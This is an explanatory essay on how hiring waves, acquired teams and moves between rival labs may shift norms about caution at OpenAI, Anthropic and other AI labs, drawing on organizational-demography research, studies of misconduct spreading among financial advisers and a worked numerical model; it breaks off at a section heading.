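# How hiring waves and acquired teams change attitudes to caution inside AI labs

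## Who joined the AI labs, and what caution means there

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most prominent. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build models and compete for the same people. Several of these labs started as small groups of researchers who thought the technology they hoped to build might do enormous harm, and who tried to work accordingly. Not everyone who has joined since then shares the founders' fears. The labs have hired thousands of people from big technology firms, finance and one another, and have taken in whole startup teams at once.

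Organizational demography, a field older than the AI labs, studies how the make-up of a workforce, including when people joined, affects its behavior. One question it covers is whether such arrivals change how careful a company is. The founding cohort is the founders and early employees who set a lab's first norms. A hiring wave is a period when newcomers arrive fast enough to become a large share of the staff.

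### What the founders feared

The founders of the AI labs had different fears about AI, and some feared it very little. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Legg had early on described advanced AI as a danger to human survival. Google bought the company in 2014. A group that included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In its tax filing for 2020, OpenAI still stated its purpose as safe AI whose benefits would spread as widely and evenly as possible. Yann LeCun, who set up Meta's research lab in 2013, has for years dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Microsoft and Amazon were large companies long before they trained large models, so they have no comparable group of founders.

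Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group left mainly because its members thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of these former employees also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei.

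An investigation by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer who interviewed current and former staff of both companies, gives more weight to personal conflict. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, an early dispute was over whether to sell artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Brockman was open to selling it to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which Amodei found unacceptable. Later the two men fought over control of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT, and Amodei felt that colleagues denied him recognition and kept him out of important meetings. Harvey (2026), in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, draws on the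 same investigation and describes a shouting match in 2020, after Altman accused the Amodei siblings of organizing negative feedback about him to the board. Amodei offered to stay if he could report directly to the board and never work with Brockman again, but OpenAI refused both conditions. The Decoder dates the departure to the end of 2020, while Harvey dates it to 2021.

The two motives are hard to separate, because a demand to report to the board is a demand for both status and a say in how fast the company moves. For norms, the exact mix of motives matters less than who left. If the people who left worried more about safety than those who stayed, their departures shifted OpenAI's average view without any new hires. This is called selective exit, where people with one set of views are more likely to leave. The departures came before ChatGPT and most of OpenAI's growth, so later recruits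 joined a company that was not quite the one its founders had set up.

Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, a loose network of technical researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing disasters from advanced AI. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists concluded that far too few people were working on the dangers of AI. Recruits from these circles hardly needed persuading that caution mattered, but hiring from such a narrow group also risks groupthink, in which close-knit people suppress doubt and agree too early.

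### Caution as a set of decisions

Norms about caution are shared expectations about when to delay, test, restrict or refuse something because it may cause harm. They differ from private opinions, since a thousand employees may each worry and assume that nobody else does. They also differ from written policy, which people can leave in place and learn to work around. Outsiders have to infer these norms from decisions, and for now people still make the most important decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how far the company's AI agents have taken over daily research work, describes people deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

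Delaying a release is the clearest example of caution. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version until that November, saying people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Delays are imperfect evidence of caution, though, because a company may postpone a launch over bugs or a chip shortage and call it prudence, while a delay made quietly for good reasons may never become public.

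A lab can also run a test that may stop a launch. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, the company began letting four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine from the inside whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. How much caution this shows depends on whether anyone has the authority and the nerve to delay a product after a bad result.

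Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 over safety concerns, and in November he addressed a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A warning raised inside a lab would reveal more about its norms, because colleagues then have to treat raising it as either a duty or disloyalty, but the public mostly hears about the warnings that failed.

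Giving up revenue is probably the hardest of these decisions to fake. Harvey writes that in February 2026, Anthropic refused to sign a Pentagon contract without firm safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while OpenAI signed within hours. The defense secretary responded by threatening to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would have cut it off from government contractors as well. Even a refusal like this may be meant to improve a company's reputation, but Anthropic did give up revenue.

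At OpenAI the stated priority has moved the other way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that a memo by Greg Brockman makes "time-discounted revenue", in which money earned sooner counts for more, the company's guiding measure. Brockman is a co-founder, which counts against blaming commercial thinking on recruits from elsewhere.

### Three ways in

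People reach the labs by three routes, which differ mainly in whom a newcomer arrives with.

In individual hiring, a lab recruits each person separately, even if it recruits hundreds in a year. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists people who joined OpenAI that year, including the global marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow, the head of Google Cloud's partner programs and the creator of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. Someone hired this way normally leaves their colleagues and boss behind, so the new team does most of the teaching. This favors socialization, the process by which newcomers learn and adopt an organization's norms. Carryover, the habits and assumptions a person brings from a former employer, works against it.

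Hiring many people from the same firm complicates this, because even those hired one by one can find each other again. Parekh (2025), in *AI*, quotes a report that former Meta employees, about a fifth of OpenAI's staff at the time, had their own channel on the company's internal chat. Hiring executives also complicates it, since even an executive who arrives alone manages other people from the first day.

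An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its people. The team moves together, usually with its manager, who now reports to someone new. Google's purchase of DeepMind was close to an acqui-hire, because DeepMind had hardly any products and Google was paying mainly for its researchers.

In a license-and-hire deal, the larger company pays to license a startup's technology and hires its leaders and much of its staff, without buying the company. The startup continues in reduced form with the remaining staff. The leaders therefore arrive with only some of their colleagues, who may well be the ones they most wanted. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in such a deal with the chatbot startup Character.AI, for its technology, its chief executive Noam Shazeer and key members of his team. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main AI model. *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini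 AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026) reports that two years later he moved to OpenAI, this time as an individual hire.

Attitudes to caution probably carry over least when people come individually from many different employers, and most when a team moves with its leader and the leader gets real authority. The size of the group relative to the lab could easily change this. A few dozen people from a startup may have little effect on a company as large as Google, while several hundred people hired individually from one firm may have a noticeable effect on OpenAI.

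### How fast the labs grew

No single source covers both companies for the whole period. The best figures for 2023 come from The Information, a technology news site. Its reporters also keep an organization chart titled *OpenAI*, which Palazzolo and Muppidi updated in November 2025 and Palazzolo updated in July 2026. Between those dates, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that relied on two unnamed people. Anthropic's latest count is more reliable because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, took it from the S-1, the registration document an American company files before selling shares to the public.

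| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11, at the nonprofit alone | not yet founded | OpenAI |
| Early 2023 | 375 (February) | 85 (start of year) | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | The Information |
| November 2025 | more than 3,000 | – | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | – | Fortune |
| July 2026 | roughly 4,500 | – | Palazzolo |
| End of September 2026 | – | 5,300 | Nolan |

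The 2020 figure is nearly useless as a measure of OpenAI's size, because by then a for-profit subsidiary employed most of the people who built its models. The later figures are good enough for rough comparisons. Even if nobody had left, the 85 people at Anthropic at the start of 2023 would make up only 1.6 percent of its staff in September 2026, and the 375 at OpenAI in February 2023 would make up about 8 percent of its staff in July 2026. The true shares must be smaller, since people have left both companies. In March 2026 OpenAI was also planning to grow to about 8,000 employees by the end of the year, with most of the new hires in product development, engineering, research and sales. At that size, more than two in five employees would have been there for less than ten months, but OpenAI's headcount had not changed by July.

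Founders can keep control of a company even after they become a tiny part of its workforce. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. A hiring wave at Anthropic can therefore change what employees expect of one another without changing who makes the final decisions.

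### How far to trust the evidence

Company filings are the most reliable source for counts and voting rights, because executives face legal liability if they mislead investors, but they are much less reliable on culture. Nolan notes that Anthropic warned investors of low morale and departures if employees, many of whom joined for the safety mission, came to feel that the company was failing its values. The warning is useful as an admission that many of the staff hold the company to that standard, but it is weak evidence that anyone has lost faith, since lawyers list every risk they can think of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound as much like a normal business as it could. If so, the filing understates how cautious its writers are.

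Profile counts rely on what people write about themselves on sites such as LinkedIn. For the figure on former Meta staff at OpenAI, journalists found about 630 people who listed OpenAI as their current employer and Meta as a past one, then divided by a total of roughly 3,000. Such a count can show that a group is large, but not what its members think, how long they spent at the old firm or whether they liked it there. It can also be badly wrong, and much depends on which legal entity a profile is assigned to. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 for June 2026, more than twice what reporters found for OpenAI, and classes the foundation as a financial services company. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives 464 for December 2025, a month after Palazzolo and Muppidi put OpenAI's headcount above 3,000.

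Most of the evidence about what happens inside the labs comes from staff who talk to reporters anonymously. Nolan's article on Anthropic's culture bases its account of the strain on three former employees and two people familiar with the company, which by then employed more than 5,000. The report on OpenAI that Parekh quotes drew on seven current and former employees. Anonymity lets people speak who would otherwise lose their jobs, but it also keeps readers from judging their motives, and unhappy people have more reason to call a journalist. These accounts deserve more weight when several people describe the same meeting or memo than when sources characterize the mood of a whole company.

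Resignation letters are signed and dated, and their writers have usually given up a good salary, which makes their stated reasons more believable. But the letters overrepresent unhappy employees, because people who leave contented seldom publish their reasons and people who stay write no letter. A run of alarmed resignations may therefore mean that a lab has grown careless, or only that its most worried employees have reached their limit.

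## What people carry from one employer to the next

No careful study of what recruits bring to AI labs from earlier employers appears to exist, and outsiders rarely see those recruits at work. The best research covers insurers, brokerages and banks, where researchers could look up employees' work histories or test the staff directly.

### What a job teaches

Claims adjusters at an insurance company learn how to investigate accidents. They also learn how hard to bargain with customers and what to do when a colleague is late, and after a few years these things feel like common sense. *Unpacking Prior Experience* (Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard, 2008) distinguishes norms, which people pick up from the culture of a company or occupation, from scripts, which are routines repeated until they need no thought. Both can persist when someone changes employers, especially if the new job resembles the old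 one.

That resemblance also causes trouble. Large insurers watch their payouts closely, and their adjusters commonly negotiate settlements down. An adjuster who moves to an insurer that charges more and competes on service may keep haggling, believing that a competent adjuster should. A manager at the company in the study described a recruit from another insurer who, when a customer complained about a late appraiser, gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. The manager thought the recruit should have called the appraiser and told him off.

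The company, which the researchers call InsurCo, had records on 1,371 applicants to its two call centers. After dropping incomplete records, the researchers analyzed 771 applicants, 197 of whom InsurCo had hired. They used the data on rejected applicants to correct for InsurCo hiring partly on experience. For each employee they had one rating of knowledge and skill and a separate rating of overall performance.

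Previous experience in the same occupation had no clear overall relation to performance, because two effects roughly canceled out. Experienced recruits had more of the relevant skill, and skill improved performance. But among recruits with equal skill, those with more experience did slightly worse. Each time the months of experience nearly tripled, performance fell by about 0.06 of a point on a six-point scale, or roughly a tenth of the typical spread between employees. Experience in unrelated occupations had no such negative effect, which fits the idea that the harm comes from old habits in a job that only looks the same.

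Dokko and colleagues expected the penalty to shrink as people settled in, but only the advantage in skill shrank. A sample of 197 is too small to prove that old habits last, but the result gives some reason to doubt that socialization eventually removes them. The penalty was smaller for employees whose supervisors rated them as adaptable and for those who felt they fitted InsurCo's culture. But people rated their own fit after joining, so a good fit may partly reflect habits they had already dropped.

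Nobody measured caution in these call centers, so applying the findings to AI labs means guessing that people will release an AI model much as they released software in their last job, because both involve a launch date, a staged rollout and a dashboard of user numbers. People will vary a great deal in how much they do this. Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019) quotes Chad Van Iddekinge, a management professor there, who found only a very small relationship between people's earlier experience and their performance at a new organization. A former employer is therefore weak evidence about any one recruit.

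### How misconduct spread after mergers

What people bring from an old employer matters more if it also changes their new colleagues. Regulators expelled the brokerage Stratton Oakmont from the industry after it became notorious for fraud. Many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere, and soon some of their new colleagues were committing similar frauds. The newcomers may have influenced them, or the dishonest ones may have picked firms where dishonesty was already welcome.

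*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) used mergers of financial advisory firms to test whether misconduct spreads between coworkers. Executives decide on a merger for the whole firm, but only some of its branches are combined with a branch of the other firm. Suppose the buyer has clean branches in Atlanta and Boston, and the firm it buys has a clean branch in Boston and one with a history of misconduct in Atlanta. After the merger, the buyer's Atlanta advisers work beside people with bad records and its Boston advisers do not. The two groups have the same employer, and neither chose its new colleagues. If the Atlanta advisers then misbehave more, the most likely reason is the influence of their new colleagues.

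In a 2015 draft with the same design, Dimmock and colleagues describe 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. They compared each adviser's record in the three years after a merger with the new colleagues' records in the three years before it, when the two groups had not yet met. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018) defines misconduct as a customer complaint that ended in a lost arbitration or a settlement of at least $10,000.

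In the published version, advisers were 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. Misconduct was still rare. About 1.8 percent of advisers in the draft's sample committed it in the three years after a merger, and a 37 percent increase would bring that to about 2.5 percent. Dimmock and Gerken also estimate that each case of misconduct led to another 0.59 cases among coworkers.

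The finding held up well in the draft's checks. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations that randomly assigned advisers to branches within their own firms, and the real effect was more than seven standard deviations above the simulated average. Leaving out supervisors hardly changed the result, so bad bosses do not explain it. The evidence was weaker that the larger of two merging branches had more influence, and that people of similar age or the same ethnicity affected one another more.

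It is less clear whether the finding reflects a change in norms. Dimmock and colleagues list several ways coworkers might influence one another. An adviser can learn from a colleague that cheating pays and how to avoid getting caught, or can absorb a branch's culture, such as a lack of respect for clients. Either would produce the same complaints. In an AI lab, one newcomer might show colleagues how to get a launch past the reviewers, while another might convince them that reviews are a waste of time. Only the second would have changed a norm, though the lab could release the same model in both cases.

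Misconduct is also a narrow measure, because it covers only rule-breaking serious enough for a customer to notice and win money over, while many arguments about caution in AI labs concern things that no rule forbids. Dimmock and Gerken write that bad behavior seems easier to learn than good, but they mainly compare people who met colleagues with bad records with people who did not. That comparison offers little guidance on whether an unusually careful recruit would make a lab more careful.

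The draft also has some evidence that habits lasted through the merger. Of the advisers who had committed misconduct before the merger, 15.2 percent committed misconduct after it, compared with 1.65 percent of the others. Advisers from branches with a bad record remained more likely to offend even after the researchers accounted for each adviser's own past conduct. The merger design can't separate the earlier branch's influence from the adviser's own inclinations, because advisers had chosen those branches and may have been inclined to cut corners before they arrived.

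### The bankers and the coins

Finance has a reputation for teaching people to put money first, and a well-known experiment seemed to confirm it. For *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. A randomly chosen 61 answered questions about their jobs, and the other 67 answered questions about things like how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew in advance which side would win, and each winning toss was worth about $20. To mimic the competition in banking, the researchers paid only those who reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

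The researchers could not tell whether any individual had lied, but honest reports should average about 50 percent wins. Bankers who had answered questions about television reported 51.6 percent, which is consistent with chance, while those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2 percent. The researchers estimated that 26 percent of the bankers asked about their jobs cheated. Similar questions did not make 133 employees from other industries or 222 students significantly less honest.

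Cohn and colleagues favor the explanation that people have several identities, each with its own norms, and follow the norms of whichever identity is on their minds. If so, bankers who join an AI lab may leave much of the bank's culture behind, unless they work with enough former bankers to be reminded of it. The experiment cannot show whether this happens, because everyone in it still worked in banking.

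Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. They saw some cheating, but asking bankers about their work did not significantly increase it in either group. The procedure differed slightly from the original; for example, the top prize was about $140 instead of $200. The questions also may not have made the Middle Eastern bankers think about banking. In a word puzzle meant to check this, 47 of the 71 who had answered questions about work completed a fragment as "clock", and only two as "stock". In the larger Asia Pacific group, the check indicated that the questions had brought banking to mind, but they still had no significant effect on cheating.

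A bigger difficulty is which banks agreed to take part. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. In a reply quoted in the Associated Press's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019), the original team said that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to participate, while the bank they had studied had been in several high-profile legal disputes over its practices.

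Both teams may be right about the banks they studied, though 128 people is a small sample even for a claim about one bank. The University of Zurich, where the original team worked, warned in a 2014 summary that the study did not show a dishonest culture across banking. The study also does not justify treating a recruit from finance as likely to cheat.

### Recruits from big technology firms

Many engineers and product managers at AI labs come from big technology firms, and OpenAI has a large group of former Meta employees. Much of what people learn at such firms is how to meet growth targets. Facebook dropped its early motto, "Move fast and break things", in 2014, but product teams across the industry still judge their work by how many people use their product and how often. Someone who has spent years working to raise those numbers may see a delayed launch mainly as lost users.

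People who join AI labs from large technology firms may bring experience of caution with them. In early 2002 Microsoft halted work on new Windows features for about two months so its engineers could look for security flaws. Since a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook, now Meta, has had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before releasing it. People who have run reviews like these, or defended a network against foreign spies, may know more about preventing certain disasters than researchers who have thought about AI risk for a decade. But reviews can also teach people to treat caution as paperwork and leave it to someone else.

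There is better evidence that people bring engineering habits to AI labs from previous employers than that they bring attitudes to caution. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that many core parts of its infrastructure reminded him of Meta's, and that engineers had built their own version of one of Meta's database systems. He also compared OpenAI's wish to move quickly to early Meta's. This is one person's impression, and the similarity does not show that recruits from Meta made OpenAI hurry, since they may have been drawn to it because it was already in a hurry.

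### Recruits from finance

A trading firm has to limit its risks to survive. Its traders usually work under caps on how much they may bet and how much they may lose, enforced by a risk department that does not report to them. They also know that a careless software release can lose a firm a lot of money. On August 1, 2012, a faulty update at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent a large number of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the company more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

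Formal trading limits do not always hold. Cohn and colleagues point to the rogue traders Jérôme Kerviel and Kweku Adoboli, who together cost their banks almost $10 billion. In the coin experiment, people in core business units, such as traders and asset managers, cheated more than those in support units such as risk management. Rahwan and colleagues found no such difference at the two commercial banks they studied. A recruit's old department may matter more than the industry, but the evidence is split. Financial discipline also may not transfer at all, because a trading limit protects the firm's own money, while much of the harm that worries AI labs would fall on other people.

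The best-documented move from trading into AI happened in China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade, started the AI lab DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money and computer chips. Liang told Chinese interviewers that the aim was basic research toward AGI, and the company lets anyone download its main models, which suggests that people from finance don't simply bring a taste for quick profit. Open release is generous but not especially cautious, because DeepSeek cannot recall a model once others have copied it. Liang also preferred to hire young graduates from Chinese universities, many of whom had no habits from trading.

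The documented cases in the American labs are individuals who once worked in finance. Mark Chen, who became OpenAI's chief research officer in 2025, had earlier worked as a trader at firms including Jane Street. Holden Karnofsky began his career at the hedge fund Bridgewater, then spent many years in philanthropy, where he directed large sums to work on AI risk, before joining Anthropic in 2025. His time at Bridgewater probably explains very little about his attitude to caution. Any claim that finance has made American labs greedier, or better at managing risk, is for now an inference from how trading firms work.

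### Moves between rival labs

Recruits from a rival lab have the most relevant experience, but they may not share the rival's norms, since some left because they disliked those norms. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month, bringing both his expertise and his objection to how OpenAI worked.

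The financial advisers followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions* (Gelman and Shoham, 2026) tracked American advisers from 2004 to 2019 and found that those with clean records were more likely to leave after misconduct at their firm increased. When misconduct rose by one standard deviation, their chance of leaving rose by 14.6 percent of the average turnover rate, relative to colleagues with a disciplinary record. They tended to move to firms with less misconduct, so this selective exit changes the firms they join as well as the ones they leave. Gelman and Shoham think the advisers were mainly protecting their reputations with clients. AI researchers don't have clients, but they may well worry about their reputations with future colleagues.

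People also bring safety expertise from Anthropic to OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, a post covering severe risks from the company's models. The appointment suggests that cautious staff do not move only to Anthropic, but it does not show how much a newcomer in that post can change.

Other moves are harder to interpret. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He said OpenAI had not failed to support such research. He left Anthropic about six months later, which gave him little time to absorb the company's norms and even less to change them. He then joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

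In January 2026, three members of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI. Returning employees are an unusual case of carryover because they bring back some of the company's own past. OpenAI had grown a great deal while they were away, so they may have remembered norms that many of their new colleagues had never known. Reports at the time focused on disputes at the startup rather than on safety, so they are not good evidence that the return made OpenAI more or less cautious.

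Anthropic has recruited two researchers best known for work outside AI safety. Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, which customers tried on public roads before it was finished. That job could have taught him to take rare, deadly failures seriously, or to feel comfortable releasing a system before it was ready. John Jumper came from Google DeepMind, where he shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it consulted more than 50 outside experts, including biosecurity specialists, about what might go wrong. Jumper may therefore know more about reviewing a risky biological tool than many people in AI safety jobs.

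## How the rate of hiring changes a company's average norms

A company's average attitude to caution can fall without anyone changing their mind, if enough less cautious people join in one year. After they arrive, the average depends on how much they learn from existing staff and on who leaves. Researchers have studied these processes since the 1980s in universities, ordinary companies and computer simulations. None of that work measured caution in an AI lab, so it can explain how a hiring wave might change a lab's norms but not how large the change has been.

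### Entry dates and turnover

Jeffrey Pfeffer, an organizational theorist at Stanford, set out the field in his 1983 essay *Organizational Demography*. He argued that the make-up of a workforce matters whatever the attitudes of each individual. People who join at about the same time, a group demographers call a cohort, face the same problems together, talk to one another more, and often come to see the company in the same way. A company that hires steadily has many small, overlapping cohorts, while one that hires almost nobody for years and then hires hundreds has two large cohorts and hardly anyone outside them.

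McCain, O'Reilly and Pfeffer tested part of this idea in 1983 on a university's academic departments. Departments with large gaps between cohorts tended to lose more of their faculty. A year later, Wagner, Pfeffer and O'Reilly studied top managers at Fortune 500 companies and again linked differences in entry date to turnover. The usual explanation is that people who joined at different times understand one another less well and get on worse, so more of them leave.

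These studies related turnover to a group's make-up at the time, but its past make-up may matter more. In *The Longitudinal Effects of Group Tenure Composition on Turnover*, Sørensen followed the careers of top managers at television stations. Managers were more likely to leave if their groups had mixed lengths of service throughout their time at the station, while the current mix generally made no difference. If AI labs are similar, employees who have lived through several hiring waves may remain more likely to leave even after hiring slows.

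These findings don't show that people left because of a disagreement over norms. The researchers knew when people joined and whether they left, but had to guess what happened in between. Members of a mixed team might argue about how to do the work, but they might also compete for the same promotions. Lawrence (1997) made this complaint about the whole field in *The Black Box of Organizational Demography*, arguing that researchers can raise such questions with only a demographic measure and an outcome, but often need more to answer them.

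### A model of hiring, socialization and departure

*Keeping the Faith* (1991), by J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, uses a computer model to simulate how a company's culture changes as people join and leave. Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they have adopted the culture that management wants. Recruits' initial scores depend on who applies and how selective the company is. Managers and colleagues then influence the recruits, and some employees leave, especially those who fit in badly. Harrison and Carroll's *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2006; electronic edition 2021) uses the same three components of hiring, socialization and turnover to study subjects including top management teams and terrorist organizations.

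Carroll had good reason to want a formal model, having complained in a Stanford GSB article (2006) that people can invent a story to justify any merger. They can say that similar cultures will get along, or that different ones will complement each other. Stories about hiring waves are just as easy to invent. Someone could say that recruits from a big technology firm will make a lab more reckless because they are used to chasing growth, or more careful because they are used to privacy reviews. A model can't show which story is true, but anyone who uses one has to state how many people came, how different they were and how much they changed.

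The published model follows every employee separately and includes some randomness. A simpler version, which follows only averages, is enough to show the logic. Suppose a company has N employees with an average score of m, and hires H people with an average score of h. Right after the hiring,

new average = (N × m + H × h) / (N + H)

Next comes socialization. Suppose the newcomers close a fraction s of the gap between their own average and some target T. Then

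newcomers' average = h + s × (T − h)

It matters a great deal whether T is the average of the older staff, the average of everyone now at the company, or a fixed standard that the founders keep teaching.

Last, some people leave. If a fraction q of the staff goes, and the leavers average l while the whole staff averaged m just before,

change in average = q / (1 − q) × (m − l)

This last equation gives the effect of selective exit, which is zero if the people who leave are typical of the company, no matter how many leave.

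### A worked example

The lab and numbers in this example are invented. Every employee reads the same 100 doubtful launch plans, and a person's caution score is the share they would delay. The lab has 1,000 people with an average score of 0.80. It then hires 2,000 people with an average score of 0.40.

| What happens | Original staff | Newcomers | Whole lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hiring wave | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
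| A. The newcomers arrive | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| B. After A, newcomers close half the gap to the original staff | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| C. After A, newcomers instead close half the gap to the new average | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| D. After A, both groups close half the gap to the new average | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| E. After B, 200 typical members of the original staff leave | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
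| F. After B, 200 of the most cautious original staff leave instead | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| G. The same 200 leave right after A, and newcomers then close half the gap to the original staff who remain | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The new arrivals cause most of the decline in caution. The average employee would have delayed 80 of the 100 plans before the wave and 53 afterward.

How far the average recovers depends on whom the newcomers copy. In B, they learn from the original staff, and the average recovers about half of what it lost. In C, they move toward the average of everyone around them, which their own arrival has already lowered, so it recovers much less. C may be more realistic for a fast-growing company, because two out of three colleagues are now new. In D, the original staff also adjust to the people around them, so everyone becomes more alike but the average does not recover at all.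 Socialization restores the old norm only if it changes the newcomers more than it changes the original staff.

The departures make little difference. In E the lab loses a fifth of its original staff, and its average falls by only 0.01. Even in F, where the leavers have an average score of 0.95, the lab's average falls by only 0.02. The timing of the departures matters more. In G the same people leave before the newcomers have learned anything from them, so the newcomers learn from a less cautious group, and the average ends up at 0.63.

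Departures can also make a lab more cautious. If 200 newcomers with an average score of 0.45 left after B, the lab's average would rise from 0.67 to 0.68. A lab can therefore have high turnover and still keep its norms if most of the people who leave never adopted them.

The example counts everyone equally, but in a real company some people influence norms more than others. The seven people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic were too few to change the average of a large company by much, but some of them had led important parts of its research. If the 200 people who left the invented lab had trained the newcomers or run the launch reviews, losing them would matter far more than the table shows. The table also leaves out any effect on those who stay, who may take a run of resignations as a sign that they should leave too.

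### When a lab keeps growing

Real hiring waves often follow one another before the lab has absorbed the first. The simple equations can handle this too. Suppose the headcount grows by a fraction g every year, with recruits who always average h. Suppose also that everyone closes a fraction s of the gap to a fixed standard F each year. The lab's average then settles below the standard by

shortfall = (1 − s) × g × (F − h) / (g + s)

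With the invented lab's numbers (F = 0.80, h = 0.40 and s = 0.5), the average settles at 0.70 if the lab grows by half every year, 0.67 if it doubles and 0.64 if it triples. No rate of growth can push the average below 0.60, because even people who arrived this year have closed half the gap between h and F. Simulated cultures in *Keeping the Faith* also generally settled at a steady level, often despite fast growth or high turnover.

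Faster growth also makes the average settle sooner, because recruits soon outnumber everyone who came before them and the company's past has less and less effect on the average. Each year, the distance between the current average and its final level shrinks to a third of what it was if the lab grows by half, to a quarter if it doubles, and to a sixth if it triples. The average can therefore be stable even when most of the staff are new.

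All of this depends on the fixed standard. If people learn only from the current average of their colleagues, nothing raises that average again. In a lab that doubles every year, it falls from 0.80 to 0.60, then to 0.50 and 0.45, and keeps falling toward the recruits' 0.40. So in a fast-growing lab, much depends on whether people keep learning the old standard from something other than the current average. They might learn it from founders who stay, strict launch rules or a long training period, but not from a written policy that everybody ignores.

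The equations also treat recruits' average caution as fixed, but a lab partly chooses it. A company that needs 2,000 people in a year probably can't be as choosy as one that needs 50. If it wants people who already worry about AI risk, it may run out of candidates. Growth could therefore lower the company's average caution in two ways, by adding more recruits and by making each batch less cautious than the last.

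In another simulation, from Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, every member of an organization influences every other, and the strength of each tie changes with how similar the two people are. When members of the same cohort had more influence on one another, higher turnover strengthened the network of influence. A large group of newcomers to an AI lab could likewise build strong ties among themselves. That would help the lab pass on norms, but those norms might be the newcomers' own.

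### Why length of service is a poor measure

Outsiders can sometimes find out when a lab's employees joined, for example from online profiles, but a wide spread of joining dates is an imperfect sign of a divided culture. Carroll and Harrison used their model to test this link in 1998, after reviewing 21 studies of length of service. In the simulations, companies with a greater spread in length of service usually had more cultural variety, but the strength of the link depended on the circumstances. Other simple explanations of the published results were also plausible.

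Another invented lab hires 500 people in the same month from ten very different companies. These recruits have all served the same length of time, but they may agree on almost nothing. Yet another invented lab hires 50 people a year for ten years from the same small circle of friends. Their length of service varies widely, but they may disagree very little.

The usual measure of spread, the coefficient of variation, causes a further problem. It is the standard deviation (how far values typically lie from their average) divided by the average. Two employees who have been at a company for one year and three years have a coefficient of 0.5. For two who have been there for nine years and eleven years, it is 0.1, although both pairs joined two years apart. A young company can therefore look more divided than an old one just because it is young. The AI labs have so many recent recruits that this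 measure would probably exaggerate their divisions.

### How quickly newcomers adapt

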